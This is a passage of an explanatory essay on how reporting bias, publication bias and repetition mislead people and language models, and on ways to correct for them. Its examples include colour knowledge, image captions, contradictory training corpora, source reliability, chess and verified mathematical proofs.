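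Readers can partly correct for this because they know why people mention things. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, showed people short conversations, such as one where a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss and then adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" People who read the addition tended to conclude that Anahita usually doesn't mean it. But the correction depended on the emphasis. When the speaker said only "She meant it", people tended to rate such events as more usual for that person than when nobody mentioned them.

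### Green bananas

Colour is a convenient test of whether language models inherit reporting bias, because people agree about the colour of a banana but seldom state it. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with counts of phrases such as "green banana". They found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

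For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in books was the typical one only 44% of the time. The language models tested did no better, scoring between 34% and 43%. Writers mentioned a colour in about 6% of references to these objects, compared with 20% for things like shirts that can be any colour. The text therefore contained little information about typical colours, and much of it was misleading.

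Larger models mostly overcame the problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to models of different sizes, with five worked examples in each prompt. On objects with one typical colour, the smallest version of GPT-3 got 20% right and the largest 82%. Google's PaLM got 53% right with 8 billion parameters and 81% with 540 billion. The largest versions' answers also correlated more strongly with people's judgements than with the book counts.

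The models may still have learned the usual colours from their training text. The researchers counted only colours directly before an object's name, in a collection of books that wasn't the models' own corpus. Longer passages can reveal the usual colour in other ways. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, a writer who mentions that a pencil is blue implies that pencils often aren't, and someone who complains that "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two. A large model may be able to use such clues, which a simple count of word pairs misses. Still, the improvement is strong evidence that a model doesn't have to repeat the most common pairing.

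### When the information is missing

Text is misleading about the colour of bananas, and on other subjects it may contain almost no information. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines the captions used to train models that process images and text together. People who caption a photograph seldom write where the objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about 2 billion, actually describe relative position.

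Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of an open model called CLIP, trained with different amounts of data and computation. More data and computation did not improve the model's answers about position or time, and hardly improved those about absence. The best proprietary models did much better, but unevenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about position 95% of the time but about absence only 42% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. These proprietary models date from 2024. Their developers don't disclose the training data, so we can't tell from the scores whether missing captions caused the weakness.

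Asking people for the missing information worked well. The researchers had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions and counted how many captions contained each kind of information.

| Information in the caption | General instructions | Instructions asking for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 44 |

They didn't have the money to train a large model on such captions. In a smaller test, they trained an existing model further on text in which 39% of the examples involved counting, and its accuracy at counting rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training it on the same amount of ordinary text raised its accuracy only to 50.7%.

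People also rarely spell out everyday events. Chi and colleagues asked models and people questions such as whether someone who thanks their boss is likely to mean it, and whether they are likely to be in tears. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 for both the usual and the unusual events (0.43 and 0.51). Success with typical colours therefore doesn't extend to every kind of common knowledge. The researchers didn't measure how often the events appear in text, so we can't tell whether reporting bias is the reason. Most of the models also changed many of their answers when the same question appeared in a short dialogue, so part of the problem may be sensitivity to wording.

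### Experiments that nobody publishes

Scientists, too, tend to publish what is interesting, and an experiment that finds an effect is usually more interesting than one that doesn't. This publication bias keeps unfavourable results out of print, whereas in the research on muscle disease that Greenberg traced, such results were published but other authors ignored them.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model how scientists come to accept a claim. Each published result raises or lowers scientists' confidence until they treat the claim as established or reject it. In this model, false claims often become established unless journals publish enough negative results.

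Suppose an experiment to test a claim finds an effect 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, and a negative one divides them by 4.75. Scientists run 100 of these experiments on a false claim and get five positive results and 95 negative ones. They publish all five positive results but only some of the negative ones. The table shows the final odds for a reader who starts at 1 to 1 and doesn't account for the unpublished results.

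| Share of negative results published | Published for and against | Reader's odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 and 19 | 1 to 6.9 million |
| 10% | 5 and 9.5 | 1 to 2.6 |
| 5% | 5 and 4.75 | 640 to 1 |

The reader grows more confident in the false claim whenever scientists publish less than about 9% of the negative results. Careless or selective analysis makes this worse. If it doubles the rate of false positives to 10% without the reader knowing, publishing 10% of the negative results leaves the reader with odds of about 890,000 to 1 in favour of the false claim.

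Frequency misleads here because the missing results are all negative. But a reader who knew the publication rate could still use the papers as evidence. If scientists publish only 5% of negative results, each published success should multiply the odds by only about 1.9, while each published failure should divide them by about 39, so one published failure outweighs five published successes. A language model trained on the same journals is probably closer to a reader who doesn't know the rate, since it can't count experiments that nobody wrote up.

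### Languages and regions with little text

News coverage varies by place as well as by subject. Acisu compared US news with deaths worldwide and found almost no coverage of malaria or tuberculosis, though both kill many people outside the United States. An American reader could correctly judge from the few articles she saw which disease kills more people and still badly underestimate the death toll of each.

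The same applies to the size of towns. Suppose English-language text mentions American towns once for every 100 inhabitants and Polish towns once for every 1,000. An American town of 20,000 people gets 200 mentions, while a Polish town of 100,000 gets 100. Ranking towns by mentions gives the right order within each country, but it puts the American town above a Polish town five times its size. The high recognition validities for cities came from comparisons within one country or region, so they don't show that fame is a good guide to size across borders.

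Within a language that has little text, frequency is more often uninformative than misleading. If most towns get no mentions or one, the counts can't rank them. Similarly, in Brzezinka's tests, models that didn't specialise in Polish had an internal signal of familiarity that barely tracked how well known Polish names were. A name that is unfamiliar to a model may therefore be famous among people whose language the model has seldom met. (A small language can also mislead when one publisher supplies much of its text, as with state media.)

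Adding text from other languages doesn't fill every gap. Kamath and colleagues tested a version of CLIP whose training data included captions translated into English. It did slightly worse than the English-only version on position and time, and much worse on counting. It did slightly better on absence, but still worse than chance. We would expect these results if speakers of every language leave out the same obvious things, but one small model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

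What is typical also depends on the place. Chi and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, because their questions mention things such as Thanksgiving. A model whose answers differed from those participants' answers might lack common sense, or it might have learned what is usual somewhere else.

### When one page is the whole record

Many subjects are covered by only one text, so frequency can't favor one claim over another. If one page names Lyon as the obscure chemist's birthplace and no other page names a town, the chance that Lyon is right is the chance that such a page is right. With the earlier figure of 40%, Lyon is more likely wrong than right, even though it has every mention there is. If the page is a careful biography that is right 95% of the time, its single mention is good evidence. The count is one in both cases, so the reader has to judge the page itself.

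Low counts are especially common for general knowledge. Gordon and Van Durme note that much of what a program needs to know about everyday life appears only a handful of times, even in web-sized collections. They also cite a test in which people judged 480 statements extracted by Knext. Statements found at least twice were rated better than those found once, but further repetitions made almost no difference. A second mention may rule out a misreading of one sentence, but a tenth adds little evidence that the statement holds in general.

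A lack of coverage is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that if the mayor of a large city resigned, we would have a 95% chance of finding at least one page about it, and that nobody would invent the story. Finding no page then divides the odds of a resignation by 20. For a village where the chance of finding a page is 2%, finding none lowers the odds by only 2%, so it is almost no evidence.

A language model faces the same problem. In the studies of rare facts, models that hadn't learned an answer tended to give the most common one for that type of question. This is a reasonable guess about a typical case, but the people and things that get written about are often not typical. Gordon and Van Durme describe an early example from Cyc, a project that began collecting common knowledge by hand in the 1980s. Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its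 records from that period was.

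## Can people or models do better than counting repetitions?

A person or model needs other information about which statements are true to correct for misleading repetition. In experiments, people got this information from feedback on their answers. A language model usually gets no such feedback while learning from its corpus, so to do better than counting repetitions, it must rely on patterns in the text, later training, or checks on the claim itself.

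### Teaching people to distrust ease

People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false, and what they learn from colour contrast can carry over to repetition. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) taught participants this by having them judge obviously true or false statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and telling them after each answer whether they were right. This feedback gave them an independent check, which Roxanne, the driver who trusted her fuel gauge, did not have.

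Later results suggest that trust in repetition is harder to change. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained two groups, 45 students in total. Every false statement in the training was in strong colours for one group and was one they had already seen for the other. The table shows how often each group then judged difficult statements true, averaged over true and false statements.

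| In training, false statements were | Easier statements judged true | Harder statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| In strong colours | 46% (strong colours) | 51% (pale colours) |
| Repeated | 62% (repeated) | 54% (new) |

The colour training reversed the usual effect, but the repetition training did not. In a second experiment, students learned that strong colours meant falsehood, then judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. They favoured pale statements by 6 to 7 percentage points, but also favoured repeated statements over new ones by more than 16 points. Unlike in Unkelbach's experiment, their distrust of strong colours did not carry over to repetition.

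Silva and colleagues argue that a short lesson can't undo a link between repetition and truth that people have learned over a lifetime. They also suggest that people can tell the two kinds of ease apart when they experience both at once. But the groups were small, and trust in repetition would also be hard to reverse if it weren't learned.

### When familiarity counts against a statement

Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments by Skurnik and colleagues in which people took familiarity as a sign of truth if they thought most familiar statements were true, and as a sign of falsehood if they thought most were false.

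Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, got a similar reversal by changing only the question. They showed people 20 statements, then asked whether each of 40 statements had served as fake news on social media. In the larger of two experiments (152 participants), people answered yes for 56% of repeated statements and 41% of new ones. In a third experiment, which did not mention social media, repetition had its usual effect. People called 69% of repeated statements true, compared with 51% of new ones. Other participants called 40% of repeated statements false, compared with 48% of new ones.

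Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret the same feeling of ease differently in different settings, perhaps because they associate social media with false stories. But the question was partly about whether a statement had circulated, and a person who recognises it has some reason to think it has. She could therefore answer yes without becoming more confident that the statement is false. The experiments also tested only how people interpret familiarity, not whether familiar posts on social media are more often false.

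### Hearing that a statement is a repeat

People can know that others have repeated a claim they haven't seen themselves, for example when a post shows how many people have shared it. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* (Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach, 2021) compared this knowledge with actual exposure in two experiments with 468 participants. Some participants saw 20 statements and then rated the truth of those and 20 new ones. Others saw no statements in advance, but each statement they rated had a label showing whether it had appeared in an earlier phase that other people had supposedly completed.

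Actual repetition raised truth ratings by 0.42 standard deviations and announced repetition by 0.18. These figures pool 357 participants and exclude a group who both saw the statements repeated and got the labels. Adding labels to actual repetition made no reliable difference.

Ease of reading can't explain the effect of a label, since nobody in that group had read the statements before. People may believe that repeated statements are usually true, as we would expect if they had learned the cue from their environment. But the researchers asked this group to answer as they would have if they had seen the statements earlier, so the ratings may partly reflect how participants thought repetition affects people.

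The larger effect of actual exposure may explain why knowing about the problem doesn't remove it. *“Questioning” the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to help people resist repetition. Warnings modestly reduced the effect of repetition, and it persisted when people were paid for accuracy or given advice from reliable sources. Asking people to check the accuracy of false statements as they read them removed the effect, but only for statements they already knew something about.

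Their own experiments presented obscure claims as questions, such as whether the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia. In the first, with 100 participants, repetition raised ratings by 0.87 standard deviations for statements but by only 0.24 for questions, which was not distinguishable from zero. Two larger experiments found a smaller but real effect for questions. One explanation is that a question doesn't assert anything, so seeing it twice isn't evidence that anyone believes the answer is yes.

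### A corpus that contradicts itself

Krestnikov tested whether a language model can favour the truth when true and false answers are equally frequent. A program generated problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. In the main corpus, every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

One version of the corpus contained random errors, such as a wrong sign at one step. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. For example, the rule might replace *a* × *b* with *a* × (*b* − 1), so 7 × 8 always came out as 49. Krestnikov then tested the models on new problems, where they couldn't recall a solution.

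When errors were random, the largest of the main models gave the right solution 59.0% of the probability (odds of only 1.4 to 1), compared with the 50% that counting predicts. None of the main models favoured the right solution when the errors followed one consistent rule. In a separate experiment that built errors differently, the right solution was slightly favoured over a single false rule. Models may therefore favour some simple false rules less than others, but Krestnikov does not know which properties of the rules matter.

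The smaller models' results are harder to interpret. After training on right solutions alone, the largest model gave them 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave them only 64.1%. A model that weak could score around 50% on the contradictory corpus even if it favoured the truth. In another corpus, where each problem appeared only once, a model with 12 million parameters already showed the advantage.

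### How comparing pairs exaggerated the effect

The first version of Krestnikov's paper, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, appeared in March 2026 and reported a much stronger preference for the truth. When half of the solutions were right and the errors were random, the smallest models favoured the right solution in 83.1% of comparisons. When only one solution in ten was right, they still did so in 66.7%.

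Each comparison was between the right solution and one wrong solution. Suppose a model only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus, and gives the right solution to a problem a probability of 50% and each of five wrong solutions 10%. The right solution is then more probable in every comparison, which would look like a preference for the truth. With one false rule, the single wrong solution also has a probability of 50%, so the comparison is a tie.

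The value of each repetition also depends on whether errors share one wrong answer or are spread across many. When they are spread out, the right answer can be the most common one even if it is rare. If only 10% of the solutions are right but the errors split evenly among more than nine wrong answers, the right answer still appears more often than any wrong one.

The revised paper's figure of 59.0% avoids this problem because it compares the right solution with all the possible errors together. The same model had favoured the right solution in 77.6% of pairs.

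### Why Krestnikov withdrew the compression explanation

The first version explained the preference by compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. One correct method covers thousands of problems, while each random error needs its own description. A single false rule is about as short as the correct one, so compression would not favor either. If this is right, the preference for the truth over a false system should grow as the false system takes longer to describe.

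An early test seemed to confirm this. As the number of competing false rules rose from one to ten, the share of pairs in which models favoured the right solution rose from 46.6% to 88.3%. But more rules also meant more possible wrong solutions, so each had a smaller share of the probability. Two experiments in the revised paper made the false system longer to describe. Comparisons with a single wrong solution still shifted towards the right one, by 32 and 16 points, but the right solution's share against all the wrong ones together stayed level or fell.

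Krestnikov then varied the rule for choosing which error to use. In different versions of the corpus, the error depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, the sum of two or three such digits, or the sum of all the numbers. The table shows the results for models with 474 million parameters.

| How the corpus chose the error | Right solution's share against all possible errors | Right solution's share against the chosen error alone |
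|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | – |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 92.9% |

The rule based on the sum of all the numbers fits on one line, but the models never learned it, and their results were the same as with random errors. The results seem to depend on whether the model can predict the error, not on how briefly a person could describe it. The last column also shows that a single comparison can mislead, since the right solution beat the chosen error in every version, even where the right solution's overall share was below half.

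The experiment does not completely rule out compression, because a learnable rule also takes less space to store. The version based on all the numbers drew on a larger set of errors than the versions based on digits. Krestnikov therefore now treats compression as a possible interpretation and has withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false system.

### Learning which sources are reliable

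A web page's source can help a model predict whether the page contains an error. If encyclopedias usually name a chemist's birthplace correctly and forum posts often don't, a mention in the more accurate source should count for more, as with the databases and websites that Dong and colleagues compared.

Training favors learning this difference because a model predicts the next word better if it gives the right town a higher probability in an encyclopedia than in a forum, where mistakes are more common. But the model also learns to reproduce a forum's mistakes when its prompt looks like a forum post. Learning which sources are reliable therefore improves a chatbot's answers only if the question or later training leads it to answer as a reliable source would.

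Krestnikov cites *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that models group truthful writers by features they share, such as a formal style. Joshi and colleagues could partly predict from a model's activations, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. They also found that training a model on true answers in some subjects made it more truthful in others. Both results fit the proposal, but a model might also have a general signal for truth that doesn't depend on who is writing.

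Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024). They trained models on definitions marked with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with the question-and-answer examples in the same training set, and those with the other did not. When the models later trained on new definitions, they made more use of those with the reliable tag. This is evidence that a model can learn how much to trust a source and then apply that trust to claims it has no other way to check.

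Real sources are less consistent than tags. A model might learn to trust a state newspaper from years of accurate football scores and weather reports, then wrongly trust its reports about the government. A propaganda site can copy the style of a news agency. Repetition can also override a preference for reliable sources. In the experiment with conflicting tables, models that favoured a government agency over a social media user favoured the user instead when the user's table appeared twice.

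### Outperforming the people in the corpus

A model can answer more accurately than any of the people it learned from if those people make different mistakes. In the earlier example, only 30 of 100 people named Buenos Aires as Argentina's capital, but a program that always gave the most common answer was right every time. Such a program in effect takes a plurality vote, in which the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

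The gain can be very large in tasks with many steps. If chess players choose a sound move 90% of the time and otherwise make a variety of blunders, each player has only a 1.5% chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder. A program that always chose the players' most common move would make no blunders, provided that the sound move was the most common one in each position.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training models on records of chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500 when it almost always chose its most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not show a similar gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the stronger players' games, which left fewer scattered mistakes that choosing the most probable move could remove.

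This effect improves on simple counting but still depends on it, so it fails when many people make the same mistake. In Krestnikov's experiments, the models' most probable solutions were right much more often when the errors in the training data were scattered than when they followed one false rule. Similarly, a vote among online bookstores gave the wrong authors for 29 of 100 books, mostly because many stores had left out the same names. A model can combine lessons from many chess games because similar positions recur, but it may have only one or two mentions of an obscure chemist's birthplace to combine.

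### Dividing out popularity

Another approach is to estimate how much a model favours famous names and then remove that preference. Abdallah and colleagues treat the probability a model gives an option as the product of two parts, one that rises with the option's popularity and one that reflects everything else. Their correction multiplies each probability by

1 − *b* × (the option's popularity ÷ the highest popularity among the options)

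and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number *b* is the estimated strength of the bias. A further step moves all the probabilities closer together, which makes the model less confident but doesn't change which option comes first.

Suppose a model gives Istanbul a probability of 0.5 and Ankara 0.3 when the question is which city is Turkey's capital, with the remaining 0.2 on two obscure towns. If Istanbul has a popularity of 1, Ankara has 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, the products are 0.20 for Istanbul and 0.23 for Ankara. The correction therefore moves Ankara ahead of Istanbul. (It also raises the two towns, but neither can overtake Ankara if they share the 0.2 equally.)

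On questions where all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 42.0% to 76.1%. Warning models that popular options might be wrong, or asking them to reason step by step, raised accuracy by at most 4 points.

These gains are weak evidence of how well the correction would work elsewhere. The right option was always the least popular in this test, so any method that penalises popular options enough will do well on it. A program that chose the least popular option without reading the question would have scored 100%.

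Abdallah and colleagues estimate *b* from the model's confidence, the popularity of the options and a small set of questions with known answers. If those questions come from the same test, their answers show that the popular options are wrong. The correction did no harm on questions where the most popular option was right, but it gained only 2.2 points there. A better test would mix questions where popularity helps with questions where it misleads, without indicating which are which.

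Even the versions of the test with random wrong options favour the correction to some extent. In the largest of the four question sets, the median popularity of the right answer was only 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, so famous options were usually wrong. This may not hold for the questions people ask a chatbot.

Removing popularity altogether would also discard good evidence. If a model were asked which Turkish city is larger and gave Istanbul 0.55 and Ankara 0.35, the same correction would turn a right answer into a wrong one. A useful correction has to depend on how well popularity predicts the particular fact. People seem to do something like this when they use fame to judge the size of Swiss cities but not their location. The correction also needs a list of options and their probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

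### Claims that reasoning can check

The methods so far adjust the weight given to each mention. For some claims, a person or model can ignore the mentions and check the claim itself. If 1,000 web pages stated that 17 × 24 is 398, anyone who worked out the product would get 408 and could dismiss all 1,000 pages.

A corpus can also contain examples of checking. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov took problems with one consistent false rule and added steps that verified the result. The smallest models then favoured the right solution in 70.9% of pairs. The revised paper doesn't measure this result against all possible errors, so the result is only weak evidence that checks in the training text help a model prefer the truth.

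Research mathematics provides much stronger evidence. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has almost 2*n* such pairs, and he found arrangements with somewhat more. He conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

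Text written before then mostly treated the conjecture as open and probably true, so a model that could only repeat the most common view would have done the same. The disproof therefore shows that a model can reach a true conclusion that conflicts with what nearly everyone has written. But it doesn't show that the same model would have doubted the conjecture if a user had simply asked whether it was true, because a short answer may still rely on the common view without the long search needed to find a disproof.

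How easily people can check the result also matters. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. Anyone can check such a counterexample by using ordinary algebra to confirm that the map meets the conjecture's condition and sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

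A reliable check makes even a poor source of ideas useful. If a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs and only one is correct, a proof checker can find it, but no calculation can find the one true claim among 1,000 about obscure chemists. Success in mathematics therefore shows what models can do when there is a reliable way to check their answers, but it is poor evidence of how often they are right when there isn't one.

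Developers can also use such checks in training, by rewarding a model for answers that pass. The model then gets the kind of feedback that Unkelbach's participants had, and this feedback doesn't depend on how often anyone has written the answer. Some of the resulting habits, such as looking for contradictions, might also help on other subjects, but the mathematical results can't show how much.

Reasoning can help assess a factual claim even when it can't confirm it. If one page gives the chemist's birth as Dijon in 1850 and another dates his first paper to 1848, at least one of them is wrong. A model might also detect that 50 pages share the same unusual mistake, or that a museum with something to gain paid for them. But a false biography can be consistent, and nothing in chemistry or arithmetic makes Lyon a more likely birthplace than Dijon, so someone has to find a record such as the parish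 register.

Many important claims can be checked partly by reasoning and partly only with outside evidence. A model can check whether the percentages in a drug trial match the number of patients, and whether the conclusion follows from the results. It can't work out from the article whether the patients existed or whether the researchers left out an unfavourable trial. Reading more articles that repeat the conclusion doesn't help with that, but checking the original patient records or running a new trial might.
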